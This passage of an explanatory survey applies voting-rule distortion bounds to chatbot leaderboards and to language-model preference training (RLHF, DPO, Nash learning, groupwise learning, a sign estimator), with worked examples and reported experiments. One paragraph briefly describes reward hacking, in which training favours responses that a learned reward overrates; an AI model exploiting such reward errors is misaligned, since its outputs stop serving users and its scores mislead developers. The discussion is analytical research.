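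A Copeland winner either beats the best alternative or beats another alternative that does. Each step can raise the cost by a factor of at most √2 in a large election, so Copeland's distortion is at most 2. The bound rises as choices become more reliable, to about 3.4 at θ = 4 and toward 3 × 3 = 9 as the noise disappears. Copeland's true distortion without noise is 5, and Goyal and Sarmasarkar note that a finer analysis would be needed to recover it.

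Random dictatorship does worse with noise because, when there are many alternatives, noise can easily change which one a voter ranks first. Suppose X is at 0 on a line and 99 other alternatives are at 1. All voters but one are at X and always rank it first. The remaining voter is at 0.1, nine times as far from each of the other alternatives as from X, so she rarely ranks any particular one of them above X. But with θ = 2, the probability that she ranks one of the 99 first is 0.55. In a large election, the voters' total distance to that alternative is about 10n times their total distance to X. The rule picks this voter with probability 1/n, so the expected ratio is about 1 + 0.55 × 10 = 6.5. With m alternatives and this voter at 1/√m, the ratio is about (3 + √m)/2, which already exceeds 3 when m = 10.

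Plurality Veto, which achieves the optimal distortion of 3 with exact rankings, has a similar weakness. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives, with X at 0 and all the others at 1. If 90% of voters are at 0.1 and the rest are at 1, only about 7% rank X first and at least 10% rank it last, so the vetoes eliminate X. The winner's total distance from the voters is then about 4.3 times X's.

| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings, θ = 2, large elections |
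|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | at most a constant |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | between order √m and order m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m |

Copeland and Borda use every pairwise comparison, so random errors in individual rankings tend to cancel out. The other three rules use only first places, or only first and last places. Borda's advantage shrinks as choices become more reliable, which corresponds to a higher θ. For θ above 2, its distortion grows like m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4 and approaches its usual linear growth as θ increases.

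These results show that a guarantee for exact rankings can fail when voters make errors. Plurality Veto's distortion guarantee of 3, for example, depends on voters correctly identifying their favourite among many similar alternatives. The results do not show which rule is best for a particular electorate, because that depends on θ and on whether people's errors follow distance ratios.

### Chatbot leaderboards

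Websites that rank language models by popular vote use noisy comparisons from many different people. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the answer she prefers. According to Gölz and colleagues, as of May 2025 the site used all these votes to fit a single Bradley–Terry score for each model and ranked the models by score.

Such a fit treats all the votes as if they came from one person. When users disagree, the scores put the models in order of their Borda scores, as long as both models in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which applies to unlimited data:

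1. At the best fit, each model's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit.
2. All models face the same mix of opponents, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average.
3. A model therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons, which is its Borda score.

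Borda's distortion bounds therefore apply to the leaderboard. Here, a model's utility is averaged over both users and the tasks they bring. A model that is slightly better at small talk could rank above one that is far more useful to a minority who write software. If β is 4.6, the bounds in the earlier table mean that the top-ranked model could provide less than a third of the average utility of another model, though never less than about 18% of it.

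In the three-alternative example, this could happen if the site showed b in nearly every comparison. The leaderboard would then put c first, although a would beat c in direct comparisons and provide 3.15 times c's average utility. But the models would be almost tied on the leaderboard, and it would take about 17,000 direct comparisons between a and c to distinguish a's 50.75% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence. A large gap in scores is more informative but can still mislead, as in the earlier example where x won 60% of comparisons and had the lower average utility.

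The guarantee also depends on how the site chooses which models to pair. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often and adapted its choices over time, so different models may face different opponents. The Bradley–Terry fit is meant to correct for the strength of those opponents, but the correction assumes that everyone shares the same utilities. For some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model's average utility can be lower than another model's by an arbitrarily large factor.

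Gölz and colleagues ask whether Copeland or maximal lotteries would give better leaderboards. Maximal lotteries would keep its guarantee of K however the pairs are chosen, as long as every pair is included, but it returns a lottery over models, and most people want a ranking from a leaderboard. The bounds also cannot show how far any existing leaderboard is from the best order, because that would require data on how much each model helps its users, which the votes do not contain.

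## How well do RLHF and Nash learning serve the average user?

Training a language model on human comparisons starts with the same statistical fit as a chatbot leaderboard. Here the alternatives are the possible responses to a prompt. A *policy* gives the model's probability of producing each response, so it is a lottery, like the output of a randomized rule. Its average utility is the expected utility of a random user who receives a response drawn from it.

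Training also has a constraint that elections lack. Developers want the trained model to stay close to the *reference policy*, the model they start with, which already writes fluent text.

### How the methods work

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a single reward, which gives each response a number, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts these choices as well as possible.
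3. The developer trains the model to produce responses with a high reward while limiting how far it moves from the reference policy.

As on a leaderboard, the fitted numbers describe a single person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user".

The usual measure of distance in the third step is *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If π(x) is the trained model's probability of response x and ref(x) is the reference policy's, then

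> KL divergence = the sum over all responses x of π(x) × ln( π(x) ÷ ref(x) )

The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, a policy that gives the first one 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always gives it has a divergence of 0.69. The divergence is larger when a policy always gives a response that is rare under the reference policy. It is 4.6 if the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, and 13.8 if it does so one time in a million.

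In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead of setting a fixed limit. They maximise the average reward minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the best one has a simple formula:

> π(x) is proportional to ref(x) × e^(r(x) ÷ λ)

where r(x) is the fitted reward. For two responses that were equally likely at first and whose rewards differ by 0.5, the odds become 1.6 to 1 when λ is 1, and 148 to 1 when λ is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward can therefore become large in the trained policy.

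*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not fit a separate reward. Inverting the formula gives every policy an implied reward of λ × ln(π(x) ÷ ref(x)), up to a constant, and DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best predict the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that this leads to the same policy as RLHF even when users disagree, again assuming that the policy can take any form. Their results for RLHF therefore also hold for DPO.

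*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) defines the trained model as an equilibrium of a two-player game instead of fitting a reward. Each player chooses a policy within the KL limit, and the first player's payoff is the average margin by which their policy's responses beat the second player's when people compare them. Practical versions approximate the equilibrium through online learning or self-play, which compares the model's responses with one another.

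### Borda and maximal lotteries

Without a KL limit, both methods reduce to known voting rules. RLHF puts all the probability on the response with the highest fitted reward. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, as leaderboard ratings do, so RLHF picks the Borda winner. NLHF's game becomes the one that defines maximal lotteries.

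The earlier bounds for these two rules then apply directly. At β = 4.6, NLHF has a distortion of at most K = 2.34, and RLHF has one between 3.15 and 5.50.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that only the order of the rewards matters in RLHF without a KL penalty, but that their sizes also matter with one. With a penalty, two reward functions that rank every response identically can therefore lead to different policies. Gölz and colleagues name this as a major difficulty in bounding RLHF's distortion, because Borda scores determine only the order of the rewards.

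Developers can also change the voting rule before fitting the rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace divided judgments about a pair with the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority. If all pairs appear equally often, the fitted rewards then follow Copeland's rule. Copeland's winner either beats a given rival by majority or beats another option that does. By the linear bounds on win rates, each of these wins can lose a factor of at most K, so without a KL limit the distortion is at most K², or 5.5 at β = 4.6. This is the same upper bound as for Borda.

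### The best policy within the same limit

Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best one that obeys the same KL limit:

> distortion = the largest value, over all populations of users, reference policies and KL limits, of
> [ greatest average utility of any policy within the limit ] ÷ [ average utility of the trained policy ]

Suppose the reference policy gives the best response one time in a million. A KL limit of 1 keeps every method from producing it often. A benchmark without the limit would penalize the training method for a loss that no method could avoid.

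The developer has to fix the limit before training. If the benchmark used the distance the trained policy actually moved, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a distortion of 1, because that policy would be compared only with itself.

Results for a fixed limit also cover training with a penalty. Suppose RLHF with a penalty returns a policy with a divergence of 2. Any policy with a higher average reward and a divergence of 2 or less would also have a higher reward after the penalty, so the returned policy must be optimal for a fixed limit of 2. Gölz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for NLHF. When the penalty is strong, however, this guarantee means little, because it compares the trained policy only with others that are at least as close to the reference policy.

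Developers have handled the KL penalty in different ways. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a feedback controller to adjust the penalty's strength during training. The lecture also shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty, on rewards that a program can verify.

### Why NLHF keeps its guarantee

NLHF's distortion is at most K for every reference policy and every KL limit, the same bound as for maximal lotteries. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is also nearly the same. Let π be the policy that NLHF returns and P the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. Both players in NLHF's game choose from the same set of policies, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so the equilibrium policy π cannot lose on average to any permitted policy, including P. Applying the linear bounds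 on win rates once then shows that the average utility of P is at most K times that of π.

The proof uses KL divergence only to ensure that the permitted policies form a closed set and that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Under these conditions an equilibrium exists, and other measures of distance that meet them give the same guarantee.

The election in which every pair tied still gives a lower bound of K, because unlimited training is a special case of training with a limit.

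### How RLHF can lose exponentially

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse than the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c. At β = 4.6, one version of their example looks like this:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Response c is best, but the reference policy almost never produces it and gives a and b about half the time each. Under a KL limit of 1, the trained model can move all its probability to a or to b, but it can still produce c only rarely. The choice is therefore effectively between a and b, and a has 4.8 times the average utility of b.

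RLHF nonetheless chooses b if nearly all the comparisons involve c:

1. When the alternative is c, users in the small group choose b 99% of the time. They choose a 50% of the time, because they value a and c equally.
2. Users in the large group choose b over c 1% of the time and a over c 2.5% of the time.
3. Over the whole population, b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 4.4%.
4. In direct comparisons, a beats b 69% of the time. But if 98% of the responses that people see are c, and a and b account for 1% each, these comparisons are too rare to matter. The Borda score is 5.6% for b and 5.5% for a.
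5. The fitted reward is therefore slightly higher for b. If the penalty is weak enough, RLHF moves almost all the probability from a to b.

Without a KL limit, the error would be harmless, because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. With the limit, the choice is between a and b, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. NLHF instead puts nearly all the probability on a, because it uses the win rate between a and b no matter how rarely people compare them.

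The shares are the same if 98 of 100 equally likely responses are copies of c, so the comparisons don't have to keep using one particular response. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

The loss grows exponentially with β because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose the large group values a at 1/β, as in the original proof. Since these users greatly prefer c, that extra utility raises their chance of choosing a over c only from about e^(−β) to about 2.7 times that. A group whose share of all users is of order e^(−β) is then enough to put b ahead. b's average utility is only as large as that share, while a's is close to 1/β.

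The next table shows the smallest group that can put b ahead in this version and the resulting ratio. These are limiting values, which assume that almost every comparison involves c and that the trained model almost never produces c.

| Chance of choosing the worst over the best | Size of the small group | RLHF in this example | NLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.8% | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 1% | 3.3% | 6.4 | 2.34 |
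| 0.1% | 0.34% | 42 | 3.46 |
| 0.01% | 0.034% | 316 | 4.61 |

When people err 10% of the time, the two methods perform almost equally well here. The exponential loss appears only when people nearly always choose a response they greatly prefer. Few human comparisons are likely to be that reliable, since annotators also misread responses and click the wrong button. The lower rows may therefore describe a rare situation.

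The example also requires c to be extraordinarily rare under the reference policy. In the version with a 4% group, b's fitted reward exceeds a's by only 0.034, while c's exceeds b's by 3.0. For the trained policy to favour b over a by 19 to 1, λ has to be about 0.012. The formula for the trained policy then multiplies the odds of c against b by about e^259. For c to make up only 1% of responses after training, the reference policy has to produce it with a probability of about 10^(−115).

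A single text of a few hundred words can easily be that improbable. A whole type of answer being so rare would be much stranger if it makes up 98% of the responses people compare. A larger group that favours b would widen the reward gap and make the example less extreme, but it would also reduce the loss.

### When comparison pairs are correlated

RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the choice of one response in a comparison can depend on the other. Gölz and colleagues show this with a chain of responses and three equally large groups of users. Each new response is worthless to the group that liked the previous one most. The other two groups each like it more than the previous one, but each gains less than half of what the first group loses. At β = 4.6, the chain begins as follows:

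| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate over the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| Third | 0.218 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| Fourth | 0.514 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Two-thirds of users prefer each response to the one before it, so each response wins a small majority of comparisons with the previous one, even though its average utility is lower. If almost every comparison is between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at each step to match these win rates. Without a KL limit, RLHF then always gives the last response, whose average utility approaches 0 as the chain gets longer.

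Average utility declines slowly along the chain. At β = 4.6, the chain needs roughly 250 responses before the first has ten times the average utility of the last. With four responses, the ratio is 1.2.

Comparisons between distant responses would reveal the problem, since the first response beats the fourth about 56% of the time, but they are so rare here that they barely affect the reward. NLHF treats every pair's win rate the same, however rarely the pair is compared, so its guarantee of K still holds.

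### The reply: matching the data to the reference policy

In the three-response example, people mostly compare responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how large RLHF's distortion is when the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) takes up this question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

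The new paper analyses RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps rewards within a set range. It concludes that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the two distributions and is not a basic property of RLHF. It measures the mismatch by the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. B is an upper bound on this logarithm.

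Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on RLHF's distortion for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In one range, which they call representative, the distortion is proportional to β × B, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order β. Every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large, so RLHF is then within a constant factor of the best possible.

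The βB result is more reassuring when B is small. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in the data as under the reference policy, B is 6.9, and βB is about 32 at β = 4.6. Because the result leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, 32 is not a bound on the ratio itself, but it shows that a large mismatch in probabilities can have a fairly modest effect.

For long responses, B can easily be much larger, because a model's probability for a text is a product over its *tokens*, the short pieces of text it generates one at a time. If each token in a 500-token response is twice as likely in the data as under the reference policy, that response alone makes B at least 347, and βB is then about 1,600. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but for long responses, a small difference at each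 token may already add up to an extreme mismatch.

NLHF also keeps some advantage when the distributions match. Its distortion is about β/2 for large β, while Gölz and colleagues state that their lower bound of about β for RLHF without clipping still applies then. At β = 4.6, as noted earlier, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34 and RLHF's is at least 3.15. A result of order β doesn't establish how far above 3.15 RLHF's distortion can go.

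Matching the overall frequencies is not always enough. In the chain of neighbours, the reference policy gives every response equally often, and so do the comparisons, except that the two responses at the ends appear half as often. The distributions almost match, but RLHF without clipping still has unbounded distortion because the responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

### Which case training resembles

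A common way of collecting data produces the favourable case. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, then draw pairs of responses from it, collect people's choices and train a reward model. If the fine-tuned model also serves as the reference policy, the two distributions match. If each pair consists of two independent draws, the chain example doesn't apply.

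If developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses or filter responses before people see them, the compared responses no longer match the reference policy's distribution. If they choose pairs that they expect to be informative, the pairs can be correlated. The theory therefore gives developers who use RLHF a reason to collect fresh, independent pairs from the reference policy.

NLHF is the alternative, but its use outside research appears limited. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used by all the leading labs. Gölz and colleagues call RLHF the incumbent and NLHF a proposed alternative, and name no deployed model trained with NLHF. There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a leading lab has used NLHF for a released model.

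NLHF's better guarantee also assumes an exact equilibrium. A practical version has to approximate it with a large neural network, and any shortfall adds to the loss. If the trained policy wins only 45% of comparisons with the best permitted policy, the proof no longer gives a ratio of K. RLHF's guarantees likewise assume an exact optimum.

### One prompt and unlimited data

Gölz and colleagues analyse a single prompt. They assume the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to that prompt, regardless of what it does on other prompts. They do not address how to predict people's preferences on one prompt from their choices on similar prompts. Oko and colleagues likewise state their result for one distribution of comparison data and one reference policy.

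Actual training depends on such predictions. Halpern and colleagues list three kinds: predicting preferences over new responses from the responses people compared, preferences on users' prompts from the prompts in the data, and the preferences of all users from those of a small group of annotators. A method with low distortion on each prompt could still serve users badly if it predicts their preferences poorly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the error caused by differences between training prompts and users' prompts from the error caused by differences between policies. At the start of training, drawing comparisons from the reference policy would remove the difference between policies but not the difference between prompts.

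The sampling bounds show why prediction is unavoidable. With one comparison per user, the error term in NLHF's guarantee is small only when the number of users is much larger than 1/q², where q is the probability of drawing the rarest response. With 1,000 equally likely responses, 1/q² is a million, so a single prompt would need far more than a million comparisons. Real prompts have vastly more than 1,000 possible responses, and developers usually have only a few comparisons for each prompt.

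Limited data also cause problems during training. As the policy moves towards high rewards, it may produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward can predict people's choices well on the original data and still be wrong about these new responses. Training then favours responses that the reward overrates, which is known as *reward hacking*. The main distortion bounds exclude this problem because they assume unlimited comparisons of every pair.

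The bounds also assume that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator who always prefers the longer response, regardless of its utility to her, does not fit this model. If many annotators share such a habit, the win rates no longer satisfy the linear bounds, and both NLHF and RLHF lose their guarantees. Unlike a KL limit or an unusual choice of pairs, a shared bias in annotators' answers affects every method that relies on those answers.

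## Can training methods do better for groups or under stronger assumptions?

NLHF's guarantee is about average utility over all users, so it can hold while one group fares badly. Suppose 80% of users value response x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 20% value y at 1 and x at 0. Without a KL limit, NLHF always gives x. The average utility is 0.8, the highest that any single policy can achieve, so the ratio is 1. But the smaller group gets a utility of 0, when y would have given it 1.

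A developer who can tell the two groups apart can give each its own favourite, which raises the average to 1. If the developer must serve everyone with one policy, a better guarantee requires stronger assumptions about people's utilities.

### Learning for overlapping groups

Chatbots with user accounts often store custom instructions, settings and memories of earlier conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to train a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. The developer lists the groups in advance, and each user makes a single comparison.

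If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF in each one. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home may belong to three groups, and she can receive only one response. Treating every combination of groups as a separate group would remove the overlap, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with very few users.

The paper's algorithm, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), instead keeps one lottery over responses for each group, called the group's *specialist*, and gives each specialist a weight. All specialists start at the reference policy with equal weights. Training on one prompt then works as follows:

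1. A new user arrives. The current policy for her is a weighted mix of the specialists of all her groups.
2. The developer draws one response from this mix and a second at random from the others, and she picks one of the two.
3. The algorithm gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the mix gave the winner a probability of 0.1 and the loser 0.3, the scores are +0.75 and −0.25, so an unexpected win counts for more.
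4. Each of her groups' specialists moves some probability towards the winner and away from the loser. If this takes a specialist beyond the KL limit, the algorithm moves it back to the limit.
5. A group's weight rises if its specialist had a positive average score and falls if the score was negative.

After the last comparison, the developer deploys the average of all the policies used along the way.

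The scores in step 3 always average to zero under the current mix (0.1 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0), so when some weights rise, others fall by the same total, apart from a small correction for changing step sizes. If a specialist kept beating the current policy among its own group's members, its weight would grow indefinitely, which is impossible when the total is nearly fixed. So no specialist can beat the policy by much within its group. A standard result for updates like the one in step 4 shows that each specialist also does almost as well as the best fixed lottery for its group.

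### Why the guarantee holds for every group

Brodkey and colleagues call the remaining gap the policy's *exploitability* on a group. It is the largest average margin (share of wins minus share of losses) by which any fixed lottery within the KL limit beats the policy among the group's members. For m responses, it shrinks in proportion to the square root of m divided by the number of users in the group, up to logarithmic factors. Adding groups to the list raises it only slightly, because the number of groups appears only inside a logarithm.

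Choosing the first response from the current policy saves data. If the developer picked both responses at random, the formula would have m(m − 1)/2 in place of m − 1. With 100 responses, a group would then need about 50 times as many users for the same bound.

Once exploitability is close to zero, NLHF's proof applies within each group. The linear bounds on win rates hold for every user, so one can average them over a group's members instead of the whole population. The group's best fixed lottery then has at most K times the policy's average utility, or 2.34 times at β = 4.6, and this holds for all groups at once. No method can guarantee a smaller factor if group membership gives no information about preferences, because the earlier election in which every pair ties could then occur inside any group.

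A guarantee for each group doesn't automatically hold for the whole population. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value x at 1 and y at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives x only to the second kind has a ratio of 2 in both groups but 3 overall, because the users who get x belong to both groups. Adding a group that contains everyone solves this.

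### When a group's ratio approaches 1

The factor of 2.34 holds however much the members of a group disagree. Brodkey and colleagues prove a better bound for groups whose members mostly agree. The second bound uses each user's *shortfall*, the difference between the utility of her favourite response and the utility she gets.

Like utilities, shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, and a user tends to choose the response with the smaller shortfall, so the linear bounds apply to shortfalls too. With unlimited data, the policy's average shortfall in a group is at most K times that of the group's best fixed lottery.

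For example, suppose members would get an average utility of 0.80 if each received their favourite response, and 0.78 from the best single response for the group, an average shortfall of 0.02. At β = 4.6, the policy's shortfall is at most 0.047, so its average utility is at least 0.753 and its ratio is at most 1.04. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the ratio is 1.

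The same argument applies to NLHF if the whole population agrees. Groups help because their members may agree more than the general population does. But if the reference policy rarely produces the group's favourite, the KL limit may rule out producing it often. Every permitted lottery then has a large shortfall, and the bound is weak even if the members agree completely.

A group's ratio can be below 1, because the benchmark is a single lottery for the whole group. If half its members want x, the other half want y, and other groups on the list separate the two halves, the policy can give every member their favourite. The best single lottery would give them half as much utility on average.

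### Coffee drinkers and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated the same four coffees from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities, with 1 as zero utility and 5 as the maximum, and set aside 375 people to help choose the groups. They chose six: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Among the 375, the preferences of people aged 45 or over, women, and less expert drinkers tended to conflict with those of the whole sample.

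The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the remaining 3,369 people and used the ratings of the other tenth to calculate each group's ratio. Each person in the training data made one simulated comparison and always chose the coffee she had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The reference policy chose each coffee with equal probability, and the KL limit was 0.5. The researchers repeated this for 100 splits of the data and took the worst ratio among the six groups each time.

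A second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", of which four were correct and two were wrong. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing.

| Method | Coffee: mean worst-group ratio | Answers: mean worst-group ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
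| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-off group got roughly 78% of its best achievable utility under NLHF and 93% under GLHF. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these ratios is 0.15 to 0.25. Nearly all the improvement comes from knowing the groups, since the same algorithm without group information (second row) does little better than NLHF. The ratio for the whole population was almost the same under both methods, at 0.99 under GLHF and about 1.01 under NLHF.

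The worst-off group did better when coffee was served at random than under NLHF. NLHF moved towards coffees that most people liked but several groups liked less. Loosening the KL limit made this worse because it let NLHF move further that way. GLHF's worst-group ratio instead improved from 1.11 at a limit of 0.05 to 1.07 at a limit of 1. In the second study, random choice did badly because a third of its answers were wrong.

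These ratios measure performance on particular ratings, and the theory didn't guarantee them. When people always choose what they prefer, β is infinite and so is K. With β = 4, the worst-group ratio for coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF, but the sample was too small for the guarantee to be very informative. Only about 435 of the training respondents were 45 or over. With the paper's constants and 95% confidence, the exploitability bound for a group of that size is about 2.6, which is above the largest possible margin of 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take more than a million respondents in total.

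The design of the experiments also favours GLHF. The researchers deliberately included groups that disagreed with the population, and they chose these groups after exploring the coffee data. They didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group information. In the second study, they used no human ratings and built each simulated reader by combining ratings that the model had given separately. The results are good evidence that one policy for everyone can neglect known groups, but they don't show how much GLHF would improve a real chatbot.

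### The sign estimator

If the developer doesn't know which groups users belong to, changing how RLHF fits its reward may help. RLHF normally uses *cross-entropy loss*, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The penalty is 0.9 if the fitted reward gives a person's choice a probability of 40%, and 4.6 if it gives that choice 1%. *The Sign Estimator* replaces this with *0–1 loss*, which counts every wrong prediction as 1 and every correct one as 0. The fitted reward then only has to predict which of two responses a person is more likely to choose, not how likely they are to choose it.

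This recovers the right order of average utilities if users' preferences vary *symmetrically*. For every user whose utilities differ from the average in one way, there must be another who differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The normal distribution, which economists often use to model varied tastes, has this property. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose x and y have the same average utility. Each user who prefers x then has a counterpart who prefers y just as strongly. Their choices cancel out, so x wins exactly half the time.
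2. Now raise everyone's utility for x by the same amount. Every user becomes more likely to choose x, so x wins more than half the time.
3. The response with the higher average utility therefore always wins a majority. A reward that follows average utility makes the fewest wrong predictions, so minimising 0–1 loss finds the right order.

If utilities are also linear in a response's features, the method recovers the average utilities up to a constant and an unknown positive multiplier. Neither changes which policy is best within a fixed KL limit. Under these assumptions, RLHF would have a distortion of 1 with unlimited data and an exact fit.

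Cross-entropy loss doesn't achieve this even when preferences are symmetric. *The Sign Estimator* shows that when the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, RLHF averages users' utilities with unequal weights, giving less weight to users with stronger preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs of responses, where p is her probability of choosing the first response in a pair. Someone who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while someone who chooses her favourite 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01.

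Symmetry excludes cases in which a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority, and these cases cause most of the problems in this subject. *The Sign Estimator* uses one to show how RLHF can fail. With β = 1, suppose 70% of users gain 1 from x rather than y, and the other 30% lose 3. On average, x is worse by 0.2, but it wins 52.6% of comparisons, so RLHF chooses it. The sign estimator would also choose x, because with only two responses both methods follow the majority.

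The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other, for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers then fitted a linear utility function with 2,880 features to each simulated person, treated these functions as their true utilities, and used them to generate comparisons.

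With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors fell from 63° with ordinary RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the reward ranked in the wrong order fell from 12–13% to 8%. The sign estimator can therefore help even when the symmetry assumption does not hold exactly, as it did not for these simulated people. It also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five types and fits a reward to each. But the researchers measured errors in the reward, not the utility lost by a trained policy, so the results can't be compared directly with a distortion ratio.

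The method's error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Minimising 0–1 loss exactly is also computationally hard, so the researchers used a smooth approximation that they made steeper during training.

### When utilities depend on a few features

Linear utilities can also improve worst-case bounds without any symmetry. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes every response by d non-negative features that add up to 1. Each voter has a non-negative weight for each feature, and her weights also add up to 1. To get her utility for a response, we multiply each feature by her weight for it and add the results. If a response scores 0.5 for brevity, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, a voter with weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 values it at 0.34.

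The model also requires the responses to be varied enough that some mixture of them matches each voter's weights. Voters report their rankings without noise. If each response has just one feature and no two responses share a feature, the model reduces to unit-sum utilities with m = d.

With unit-sum utilities, the bounds grow with the number of responses, which is practically unlimited for a language model. In the linear model, Ge and colleagues obtain bounds that depend only on d. Their deterministic rule, *maximum coordinate plurality*, first finds the response that scores highest on each feature and then holds a plurality vote among those responses. The proof that its distortion is at most d³ is short:

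1. A voter's d weights add up to 1, so she puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature.
2. Since some mixture of responses matches her weights, at least one response scores 1/d or more on that feature. The rule's shortlist includes the highest scorer, which she values at 1/d² or more.
3. The shortlist has at most d responses, so the winner gets at least n/d of the n votes. Its welfare is therefore at least n/d³, and no response can have a welfare above n.

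Their best lottery adapts the stable lottery rule. It uses committees of √d responses and replaces the uniform random draw with a lottery that guarantees every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d.

| Rule | Needs to know the features? | Distortion with d features |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic rule | – | at least order d² |
| Maximum coordinate plurality | yes | at most d³ |
| Plurality | no | order d × (m or n, whichever is smaller) |
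| Any lottery | – | at least order √d |
| Linear stable lottery | yes | at most 2√d |
| Stable lottery with committees of 2d | no | at most 4d |
| Random dictatorship | no | between order d and order d³ |
| Harmonic rule | no | no bound in terms of d |

The harmonic rule fails because of duplicates. Suppose every voter wants feature 1, which only one response has, while the other 999 responses are copies of one another and have only feature 2. Everyone ranks the response with feature 1 first, but the harmonic rule picks it only about 7% of the time because the copies collect so many points for lower places. Language models produce many near-copies. Ge and colleagues' bounds stay the same however many copies there are, because a copy adds no new feature and no information about voters' weights.

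With 100 features and a million responses, the linear stable lottery guarantees a ratio of at most 20, compared with 2,000 for the original stable lottery rule. But language models typically represent text with thousands of features. Even if the 2,880 features in the sign estimator's experiment met the model's conditions, the bound would be about 107. When choices are noisy, NLHF's bound of K stays below 20 until β reaches about 40, for any number of responses. The linear bounds are therefore most useful when people's rankings contain almost no errors.

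Ge and colleagues also show how to compute the choice or lottery with the lowest distortion for a given set of rankings and features. They tested this on samples of 100 voters and 25 films from the MovieLens ratings, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. Distortion fell as they used more features, although the theoretical worst case rises with d. These people's rankings therefore seem to differ from the ones that force high distortion in the proofs.

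### People who answer strategically

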